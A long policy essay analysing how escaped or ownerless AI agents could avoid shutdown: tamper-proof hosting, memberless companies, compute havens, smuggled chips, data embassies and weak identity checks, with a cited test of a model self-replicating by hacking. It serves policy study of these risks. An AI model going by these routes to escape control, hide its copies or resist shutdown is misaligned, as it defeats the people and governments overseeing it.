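*Sovereign Agents*, by Botao Amber Hu and Helena Rong, argues that the systems AI agents run on can give them the same protection. Hu and Rong call it infrastructural sovereignty, meaning that no single party can in practice shut a system down. It comes in degrees. An agent on an ordinary cloud has almost none, however clever it is, because the cloud company can close its account.

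*Sovereign Agents* gives the example of Spore.fun, a platform where AI agents raise money by issuing their own digital tokens and can create new agents. The agents' keys are held in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The machines belong to independent operators who rent them out through a blockchain marketplace. According to the paper, even the people who launched an agent cannot take its keys or shut it down. Truth Terminal, an AI persona that obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, had less protection because X could suspend the account it depended on.

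The paper overstates how hard such systems are to stop. It claims that Ethereum-style networks penalise operators who refuse particular transactions, but the New York Fed study found that builders and proposers refused Tornado Cash transactions for months, and that the blocks without them paid higher fees on average. A sealed chip protects an agent from being read or altered, but the operator can still turn the machine off without knowing what is running on it.

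An agent could avoid that risk if its model ran on the blockchain itself, as Tornado Cash does, but this would be far too slow. During the New York Fed study, an Ethereum block could hold 30 million units of computation, and a multiplication used five of them. A very small language model with a billion weights needs about a billion multiplications for each word or part of a word. Producing just one would take up the entire network for more than half an hour. An agent can therefore keep its money and some simple rules on a blockchain, but its model has to run on someone's chips.

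This leaves two large differences between Tornado Cash and an AI agent. First, thousands of computers hold a copy of the mixer as a by-product of running Ethereum, and an operator cannot drop it without leaving the network or breaking with everyone else on it. A large model occupies scarce chips that their owner could easily rent to someone else. Second, an agent has to pay for its server every month, while the mixer has no bills. Its users pay a fee for each transaction, and other people's transactions keep the network going, so the contracts can sit unused for ten years and still work the next time someone uses them.

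For an agent that supports itself, the need for payment matters more. To unplug a machine, the authorities must find it and persuade or force somebody to act, but an agent that runs out of money loses its server even if nobody locates it. Suppose an agent earns $20,000 a month and pays $10,000 for its server. If sanctions cut its income by 72 percent, as they cut Tornado Cash's transactions, it would have $5,600 and could not pay. Tornado Cash survived the same fall because it had no expenses. Chips may also become less scarce as smaller models improve, but even a small model will need electricity.

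Tornado Cash could weaken this pressure. An agent could use the pools to hide where its income came from, and no one could refuse it service as a bank could. The agent would still have to find a hosting company willing to take money with no visible history, and several exchanges stopped accepting such money in 2022. If a government or a wealthy supporter paid the bills, cutting off the agent's customers would not stop it, and the authorities would again have to find the machine it runs on.

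## Company law for businesses run by software

An AI agent cannot own money, sign a lease or sue a customer who refuses to pay in its own name, but an agent that controlled a company could in practice use the company's rights to do all three. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this giving software legal "housing".

A company also has legal recognition abroad, which a certificate from a register of AI agents would lack. A business formed in one country can trade in almost any other, and courts usually apply the law of the place where it was formed to questions about who runs it. A haven could therefore supply only the paperwork. For example, an agent might rent a server in Malaysia through a Wyoming company, and Wyoming would collect its fee without hosting any hardware.

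### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that existing American law already lets software run a company without any human owner. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC). The owners of an LLC are its members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets most of its rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives four steps:

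1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and any equipment it needs to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, leaving the company without members.

The operating agreement remains in force and gives the program's decisions legal effect. The program would not have to be very capable, but it would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

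Someone who stole a model could not properly complete the third step because they would have no ownership to transfer, and the developer could sue the company that received it. The method suits someone who builds an agent, or downloads one that its developer gave away, and then deliberately lets it go.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, argues that an LLC without members stops being an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern answers that a definition cannot override a law's operative provisions, and that New York's plainly allow for a company with no members. Those provisions allow the company 180 days to find a new member, or whatever other period the operating agreement provides. Virginia sets no default time limit.

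Bayern is probably right that the definition does not settle the matter. But a grace period seems meant to save a business whose owner has died, and a judge might well refuse to let an operating agreement extend it to a thousand years.

Bayern describes two other methods that avoid the problem. A founder can set up two LLCs, make each the sole member of the other, and then leave both. Each company still has a member, but no human owns either. Or the founder can keep human members and make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, requiring 990 of their votes to overrule the program, and paying 20 of them to always vote no.

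These arrangements need to work in only one state, because the others would normally defer to that state's law on how the company governs itself. Operating agreements are also private, so the arrangements might go unnoticed. Bayern adds that a founder could put a false name on the form, which is perhaps his most important point in practice.

### Why criminals might want one

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, doubts that the four steps work but accepts that the pair of LLCs would. LoPucki argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime, because a program cannot be arrested or imprisoned. The program would trade under the company's name, so customers and suppliers need not learn that no human is in charge. In LoPucki's grimmest example, a program matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell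 companies.

A company would help an agent spend criminal money in the legitimate economy, where landlords and equipment suppliers want a contract. It would help less with the crimes themselves, since ransomware groups collect cryptocurrency without forming a company. Registration also gives courts assets to freeze and an address for legal papers. Even if an agent cannot go to prison, a freeze could leave it unable to pay for its own server.

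LoPucki thought that cost might hold such companies back for a while. He estimated that the hardware for a modified copy of IBM's Watson, a 2011 system, would cost $500,000 to $1 million. People can now download far more capable models for free and rent the hardware by the month.

LoPucki also argues that governments will find it almost impossible to forbid these companies, for four reasons. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries. Companies can easily move to another jurisdiction. Governments do not know who controls the companies they register. Governments also compete for registration fees, so any government that tightened its rules would lose business.

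The claim about most countries looks too strong. Bayern and colleagues report that the prevailing view among German lawyers is that a company can exist without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. A German limited company must also have a human managing director, and a British company must have at least one human director. That human could do whatever the software recommended, so these rules do more to ensure that there is someone to sue or prosecute than to ensure human control.

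Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that Tesla and SpaceX left Delaware for Texas, and argues that firms staffed by AI will have even more choice of jurisdiction because they have fewer employees and managers tied to one place. An AI agent could also form a new company elsewhere instead of moving an existing one.

### What Delaware is considering

Delaware is a good test of the claim about fees. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the state collects more than $2 billion a year from over 2 million companies, about a third of its revenue. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban posted online that a state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied, "On it!" By June, a state committee had a draft law, and the secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge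 benefit" to revenue.

Delaware's motive fits LoPucki's theory, but its draft bill is stricter than the theory predicts. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) for use in a supervised trial. An AI agent would manage the business and sign contracts for it. Each AIC would have exactly one member, which could not be another AIC, and would dissolve if it lost that member. Those rules would block Bayern's four steps and stop two AICs from owning each other.

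Applicants would have to swear that they can shut the agent down, which nobody could truthfully swear about an escaped system. The agent would have to record all its actions. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the state could dissolve the company earlier if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a crime.

The member would not normally pay the company's debts if the company had enough capital. The member would be liable, however, for using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or for letting the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the agent could file lawsuits, but under the draft only the member may sue in the company's name. If the member disappeared, the agent could therefore not sue a host that cheated it.

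During the trial, the member must be a Delaware company or similar entity, but the draft does not expressly require a human to own that entity. Two ordinary LLCs that owned each other might therefore meet this requirement. They would still need a human contact and the approval of a committee that includes the attorney general, which makes this a poor way for an escaped AI system to hide. The gap would matter more if Delaware made the AIC permanent and dropped the committee, as it hopes to do after a successful trial.

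In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) reports that nobody had introduced the bill by November 19. She also points out that it would exempt many of the companies' filings from public records law, so outsiders would have trouble checking how the trial went.

Supporters argue that strict rules at home need to be paired with a lawful option. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), Delaware's secretary of state and the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software, warn that AI business will move offshore to anonymous infrastructure unless it has an accountable home in the United States. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the secretary would run the programme and Norm Ai is helping to design it. The warning is plausible for ordinary firms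 that want limited liability, but it has little relevance to an agent trying to operate without an owner, since the AIC would require one.

### Other new company forms, and laws against AI personhood

Some jurisdictions already let decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) register as companies. DAOs are groups that make decisions through programs on a blockchain, called smart contracts. Wyoming's 2021 law let an LLC leave its management to smart contracts, but only if someone could still update them. The Tornado Cash pools, which nobody can change, would not have qualified. A second Wyoming law, for nonprofit groups, has required at least 100 members since 2024. Neither law gives software rights of its own.

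The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022 and leaves much of the work of administering it to a private company, as it does with its ship register. Smart contracts can manage a DAO there, but people who control a large share of the votes must identify themselves. The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, has let blockchain projects set up foundations since 2023, but a council must run each one.

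Argentina went furthest when its government sent Congress a bill on May 29, 2026, to replace a 1972 company law that, according to El Cronista, makes no provision for a company without people. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), AI agents or robots could run the new companies, which could hold assets and sign contracts without human shareholders. Even the most autonomous version would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It would also need a human compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

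The promoter's liability would help someone who lost money in the company's first months, but it is less clear whether it would help a victim five years later. *Algocracia y DAO*, an Argentine legal analysis by Fossaceca, adds that administrators would be liable for harm from their own deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of their powers or breaches of the law. That would leave out harm that nobody intended or foresaw, the kind people worry about most with AI.

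President Javier Milei argues that giving AI-run businesses a legal category would make them easier to regulate, because officials would have a named company to deal with. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that the category would create the gap in liability that company law exists to prevent. Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports that Argentine senators raised similar worries, as well as concerns about money laundering and jobs. The Senate committee took the bill up again on August 11, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026). Later that month, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to change the bill, chiefly the part on automated companies. A separate bill in the lower house, the Argentine Chamber of Deputies' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*,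 combines provisions for automated companies with provisions on human responsibility and the identification of the companies' real owners.

Several American states have instead moved to deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A Missouri bill, *HB 1769*, would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying. Laws of this kind may not affect Bayern's method at all, because LLCs have been legal persons for decades and in his scheme the software only makes the LLC's decisions. A 2025 Ohio bill comes closer to addressing the problem, because it would prohibit AI from serving as a company's director or manager.

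So far, competition for fees has produced more proposals than permissive laws, and both Delaware and Argentina kept a role for humans in their drafts. LoPucki expected a race towards no meaningful regulation, but these governments seem to want to offer legal entities that banks and courts elsewhere will accept. Bayern's argument, however, requires only one permissive jurisdiction, so it would still hold if the others kept stricter laws.

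### Finding the owner

LoPucki's claim that governments do not know who controls their companies was accurate for most American states in 2018. These states did not ask for owners' names, so they could not give the names to the police. A federal bill to change this had been before Congress for nine years, and LoPucki thought it was unlikely to pass.

Contrary to LoPucki's expectation, Congress passed such a law in January 2021, the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024 it required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the US Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which brought the result close to what LoPucki had expected. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners.

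The EU has kept its registers of company owners but restricted public access to them. In November 2022 its highest court struck down the rule that opened them to everyone, and a 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. Britain's register is still public. For years people could register almost any name, but in November 2025 Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities.

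American money-laundering rules, unlike the tax-reporting rules, require banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a new business customer, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Bayern's 1,000 strangers would each own a tenth of a percent, so none would meet the ownership threshold. But the company still could not truthfully name a person who runs it.

An AI agent that had escaped human control could pay someone to pose as its company's manager. People already do this for human criminals, often for little money, and a bank may not discover it. But the person could empty the account or talk to the police, so the agent would depend on a human again. The agent could avoid banks by using cryptocurrency if its landlord and suppliers accepted it.

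### Registering agents that obey the law

Dean Ball wants governments and companies to make self-sovereign agents visible instead of banning them all. In Hyperdimensional, he argues that an agent with no legal way to support itself would have more reason to commit crimes, and he compares a total ban to the War on Drugs.

Under Ball's proposal, every agent would carry a permanent identifier, much like an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a responsible human user. An agent with no such user would have its own identifier and could trade as long as it behaved. If it committed crimes, businesses would blacklist it and its assets would be frozen. By default, such agents could not buy houses or operate bulldozers. Ball would protect anonymous speech online but not anonymous access to large amounts of computing power. He admits that nobody is close to building this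 system and expects it to fail if the federal government leads the work.

The drug comparison seems weak. People who want heroin cannot buy it legally, but a customer who wants a translation can get it from an AI system that has an owner. Banning ownerless agents would therefore do little harm to their honest customers, and many agents might run out of money before they became skilled at crime. Ball's argument is stronger for agents that already have the skills to steal, because a ban would leave them with no legal business to lose.

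A more basic difficulty is that a blacklisted agent could start a copy of itself and apply for a new number. Ball considers blacklisting a whole model family for the crimes of some members, which might give AI systems that do research a reason to align their successors well. But this would punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and a slightly retrained copy might pass as a different model.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* proposes attaching the identity to a company instead. Humans would own this "A-corp" and AI would run it. A victim could sue the same company and claim the same assets however many copies of the agent it used. This handles copying better than numbering each agent, but it would leave out the ownerless agents that Ball wants to bring into the open.

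Others object to giving such agents any legal status. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, wrote in response to the Argentine bill that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI would risk obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. This objection is strongest against an agent with its own number and no owner, because whoever released it could blame the agent when something went wrong. Registration could also make a mistake harder to undo, because once thousands of businesses relied on a registered agent, they would have reason to oppose shutting it down.

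Ball answers that these agents will exist whether or not anyone approves of them. Even so, the register would be only as reliable as the least careful registrar whose identifiers people accepted. If a cloud company accepted identifiers from a state that sold them without checks, it would know no more about its customers than it does now.

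## Which countries could run a fugitive model

A Wyoming company can lease a server, but the server has to be located in some country, and most countries have few servers with AI chips, which are expensive, scarce and mostly in the United States. How much this restricts an escaped AI system depends on how many copies of the model its aims require. One copy needs very little hardware, but a thousand need a great deal.

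### One copy, a thousand copies and a new model

In *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts the weights of the top downloadable models at around 1 terabyte. Companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so 1 terabyte is only a reasonable guess for those.

Copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a speed that many data centres can manage, and 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Either way, the copy would be finished long before a foreign court could answer a request for help.

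To run the model, a operator needs chips with enough memory to hold its weights and the text it is processing. One server with eight 192-gigabyte chips is enough, since it has 1,536 gigabytes in total. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists 141 gigabytes for one recent chip and 288 for a newer one. Eight of the first or four of the second would barely hold the model.

If these chips rent for $3 an hour each, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month, roughly a senior engineer's pay. The real price may be higher. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported in May that chip production could not keep up with demand and that costs were rising.

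One server can also handle many tasks at once. If each server could run 50 agents (an invented figure), the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July incident would have needed 24 servers, costing about $415,000 a month in total.

| Task | Chips | Rent for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Running one copy | 8 | $17,280 |
| Running 1,000 copies | 8,000 | $17.3 million |
| Training a frontier model | 10,000 to 100,000 | $22 million to $216 million |

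The training figures use Barnett's estimated range for how many chips a frontier model may need. Running a thousand copies would take almost as many chips as the low end of that range. The copies would still be easier to house, because they can run separately in different buildings or countries, while chips that train a model together normally need very fast connections to one another.

### Why a trained model is hard to take back

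Barnett argues that it would be far easier never to train a dangerous model than to control it afterwards. To stop people from training such models, a government has to watch a limited number of very large data centres. Once a model exists, the government also has to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Deleting the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save many intermediate versions. A developer might secretly keep a copy, or a thief might have taken one before the monitoring started. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

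The paper rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, but the spread of untracked chips as only difficult to reverse. An agent that could find its own computing power and copy itself would be even worse. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

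This argument works best for a model that could do enormous harm from a single server. Some models might be that dangerous, but others might need thousands of copies, or very long computations, to do anything catastrophic. Barnett concedes that the second kind may be dangerous only on large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring. For those models, the location of the world's chips still matters a lot.

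### Where the chips are

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines how much computing power is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own it, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. It covers nine cloud providers with about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large data centres, had AI chips. These regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training.

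Most countries therefore have no AI chips from a large public cloud. But the count leaves out private and government data centres, as well as the small hosting firms where a fugitive model might look first. It also counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is still growing and reached 78 percent of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Yam News' *US Takes Over 70 Percent of Global AI Compute* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slow.

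That leaves about 18 percent of the computing power for everyone else, presumably most of it in Europe, the Gulf, Japan and other places that trade heavily with the United States. Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot legally buy advanced American chips. Nobody has a good estimate of their computing power, but it must be a tiny fraction of the total.

A country may need only a tiny fraction of the world's computing power to run a fugitive model. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of work. The world had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A country with one ten-thousandth of that total would have about 2,000. An eight-chip server of the kind described above counts as about 20, so that country could run around 100 copies of a stolen model, but it could not come close to training a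 competing one.

Data centre ownership narrows the list of countries further. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. American law can apply to these companies' data centres abroad, so an Amazon data centre in Bahrain would be a poor hiding place regardless of the Bahraini government's position. A locally owned data centre with chips already paid for would be a better one.

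A haven could also buy Chinese chips, which would free it from American suppliers. Few are available for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Chinese companies want all the chips they can get. But someone who needs only eight chips would be buying a tiny fraction of Huawei's output.

### How chips reach places that may not buy them

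The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still supplied many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the amount each is likely to sell. The results are fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000, but both rest on guesswork. The detection rate assumed in the first method, about 25 percent, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate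 fraud.

Trade statistics also suggest that AI chips are being smuggled into China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, conclude that many of the servers entering China through Malaysia and Indonesia must contain AI chips, because the average one costs $350,000 to $450,000. Neither result proves smuggling by itself, since countries' import and export figures never match exactly, but together with the indictments they leave little doubt that it is happening.

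The largest alleged schemes involve warehouses full of hardware. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's complex ownership structure may have ties to China. Courts have not ruled on most of these allegations.

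The small cases are more relevant to a fugitive model. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six older Nvidia chips and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60. A 1-terabyte model would fit on the merchant's chips but not the student's. Export controls that kept 99 percent of restricted chips out of a country would be very effective against its AI industry, but might not stop a gang from getting one server.

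Smuggling into other countries is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) describes American controls as aimed at Iran and Russia as well as China, and notes that ordinary American chips turn up in Russian cruise missiles. Those chips are much cheaper and easier to find than AI chips, but a smuggling network that can deliver them can probably learn to deliver AI chips for a high enough price.

### Renting abroad, and the rules of November 2026

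A customer who cannot import chips can rent them in another country. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes Chinese engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. Someone with stolen model weights could carry them abroad on a single drive and rent servers in the same way.

Until recently, American rules generally allowed this. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put a new rule into force. BIS (2026) says it should prevent buyers from getting around the chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes:

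- A data centre abroad needs an American licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes foreign subsidiaries of those companies.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Sales to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.
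- The rule restores earlier licence requirements for several other groups of countries.

The effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. But under the rule, Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from China, and Congress has yet to pass the further restrictions it is considering.

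These rules would catch a fugitive model only by accident. They apply according to where the customer's company or its parent has its headquarters, so they would not cover thieves with a front company in Portugal. A self-sovereign agent has no headquarters, and one server is unlikely to count as "significant" computing power. The rules do make chips scarcer in several countries where local firms might otherwise have rented them out without asking many questions.

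The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip exports. Earlier in 2026, it began to license the sale of some slightly less advanced chips to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) lists the conditions, which include identifying the end users and preventing unauthorised remote use, and questions whether anyone can enforce them. American inspectors would have trouble checking who logs in to servers in China.

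Chips could also report their own location. In one design, a trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers in different cities could narrow down the chip's position.

Barnett recommends that governments require new chips to prove where they are and to stop working if they cannot. Without the second requirement, a smuggler could avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. The millions of chips already sold would not have the feature. A location check also would not detect a stolen model running on a chip in a permitted location. It would mainly help keep hardware out of havens.

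### Checking who rents the machine

If a fugitive model rents computing power, the cloud company could discover it. The company can ask for identity documents, check them against sanctions lists and look into who owns the customer, but many companies ask for little more than a payment card for small accounts.

Even careful companies have trouble with determined customers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) recounts Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges to copy the abilities of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic sells access to a model rather than to servers, so it could see what the customers were asking. A company that rents out servers usually sees much less, and some customers pay for encryption that hides their work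 from the company entirely.

The Atlantic Council compares this with companies that sell spyware. When Israel restricted QuaDream's exports, for example, the company reached European customers through a subsidiary elsewhere. The council concludes that governments should follow resellers, investors and key employees from one company to the next, instead of listing company names. That might work against thieves, who tend to have colleagues and a history that governments can trace, but an agent that hired a new front person for each account would leave fewer connections to follow.

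Governments don't know much about who uses rented chips, even when the customers are large and legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers. Its main conclusion is that nobody outside the providers knows the actual number. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States cannot enforce its existing policies unless it requires providers to identify their customers.

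Such a scheme would help most against large users. Barnett suggests going further and discouraging sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent from big cloud companies instead. This would put more machines where inspectors can find them, but it would also make the scheme depend on identity checks that currently let 25,000 false accounts through.

### Why governments want data centres

Countries compete to host AI data centres. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes governments offering cheap energy, fast permits and large subsidies. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also invested directly in AI companies. Local opposition and slow grid connections have made data centres harder to build in the United States.

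Countries also compete through their laws. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use their AI, privacy and copyright laws to promote national interests, while companies try to shape those laws and exploit the differences. If every country sets its own rules, companies can choose the mildest. If countries respond by closing their markets to one another, everyone bears the cost of incompatible systems. Lancieri expects groups of like-minded countries to agree on common rules, but doubts that a worldwide agreement would survive such large conflicts of interest.

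This competition probably weakens ordinary regulation, but it doesn't necessarily make the same countries willing to shelter a stolen model. A government that has spent billions to attract Microsoft wants more American chips next year, and a reputation for hosting stolen American weights would make them harder to get. The risk is greater in a country that joined the competition and built data centres but failed to attract reputable tenants. The data centres' owners would have debts to pay and idle chips that lose value quickly.

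Hosting data centres also gives a government power over the companies that use them. Brookings warns that a host state can use its own law to compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates, and that the United States could come to depend on machines it does not control. A host government could therefore steal a model's weights itself, and its intelligence service might find them easier to get from a data centre in its own capital than from one in Virginia.

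### Machines under another country's law

Some governments keep computers abroad in "data embassies", which the host state promises not to touch. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, so that its records would survive an invasion or a cyberattack. Monaco later made a similar agreement with Luxembourg.

The usual law on embassies does not cover digital embassies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains that each depends on its own treaty, which sets out who has jurisdiction and who may enter. Estonia's agreement applies "in the spirit of the Vienna Convention", the treaty that protects ordinary embassies. The institute expects later digital embassies to run live government services and, eventually, large AI systems for countries that cannot afford their own data centres. It admits that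 nobody knows how well the treaties' promises would hold up in a crisis.

Saudi Arabia proposed to take this much further. In April 2025, its communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that described three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would run its own data centre on Saudi soil under its own law, with immunities set by treaty. In an extended hub, a company would run the data centre under the foreign country's law, again by treaty. In a virtual hub, a provider's customers could have their data governed by the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts would help enforce that state's orders.

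For a fugitive model, the effect would depend on whose law applied. Thieves who rented space in a virtual hub under French law would be worse off than in an ordinary Saudi data centre, because a French judge could order the machine shut down and a Saudi court would assist. A private hub could be a haven if its owner were a government that refused to cooperate. The host state's police could not enter, and the host could truthfully tell other countries that it had promised to stay out. A state with hardly any chips of its own could therefore run a stolen model in a country that had plenty.

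This arrangement would need a host country willing to sign such a treaty, and the first agreements are likely to be between allies. The host would also still control the electricity. Governments negotiating these treaties could deal with most of the problem by excluding stolen weights from the immunity, much as the permitted uses of an embassy are limited, but they would have to do so before the machines arrived.

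### Whether a fugitive needs a haven at all

Permissive jurisdictions may matter less than they seem to, because an escaped AI system could also run in a strict country. The United States has most of the world's chips, and millions of legitimate customers for the system to hide among. Secrecy would protect a single copy as well as a haven would. Someone who stole a model and ran it in a garage in Ohio, on one server bought with cash, would be breaking serious laws, but the police would have to find out about the server before they could act.

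A fugitive model might not have to pay for computing power if it can hack into other people's machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a model copied itself across deliberately vulnerable machines on three continents.

Stealing a model may not be worth the trouble either. Many companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in hacking ability. A criminal who can wait six or seven months can get a similar model legally and for free. Someone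 who wants to release an autonomous agent can also start from a downloaded model, which leaves no theft for a developer to report.

This is a very good objection to the idea that closing havens would keep dangerous models under control. It is a weaker objection to the idea that stolen models are valuable, because Raschka compared models that the public can use. A thief inside a laboratory would presumably take its newest model, which might be well ahead of them. Six months can also be a long time for a bank whose software has flaws that only the newest models can find.

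A fugitive model could probably use hijacked machines only temporarily, because their owners would notice the lost computing power. Staff at a badly run university cluster might take weeks to notice eight busy chips, but few operators could overlook the loss of a hundred servers.

### What a haven would still add

A haven would be most useful to a system trying to expand. At a thousand copies, the rent in the example comes to $17.3 million a month. A cloud company requires a contract and a credit check from a customer that size, and its sales team would probably want to meet the customer in person. The system could avoid this scrutiny by spreading its copies over hundreds of small accounts, but each account would need a plausible owner and a way to pay.

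A host country that left the system alone would also let it stay in one place. If investigators in strict countries found and shut down 10 percent of hidden copies each month, only about 28 percent would last a year. A system that kept replacing lost copies could survive much longer if investigators found them one at a time, but the logs and payment records from one machine might lead to the rest. A hidden system would have to spend much of its effort on moving and on keeping its copies from being traced to one another, while one with a safe host could spend that effort on long projects, such as training its own successor.

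Finally, a haven would let thieves sell access to a stolen model openly. Thieves using a hidden server have to conceal it from their customers as well as the police, because any customer might be an investigator. With a host country's protection, they could advertise, publish prices and answer complaints, as bulletproof hosting companies do. They might attract ordinary companies that wanted a leading model at half price and did not look closely at its origin.

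Few countries could offer all of this. A small permissive state could let a few dozen copies run openly for years, but it would not have 8,000 spare chips. The United States and China have enough, as do some countries that have built large data centres with American hardware. Those countries have probably had to make commitments to the US government about who may use the chips, and they will want its approval again to replace the chips when they wear out.

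## What states may do about a host that refuses to act

Suppose investigators trace a series of cyberattacks on hospitals to a stolen AI model running on 40 servers in a data centre abroad. Their government sends the evidence to the host government and asks it to switch the servers off. A month later, the model is still attacking hospitals and the host government has not replied.

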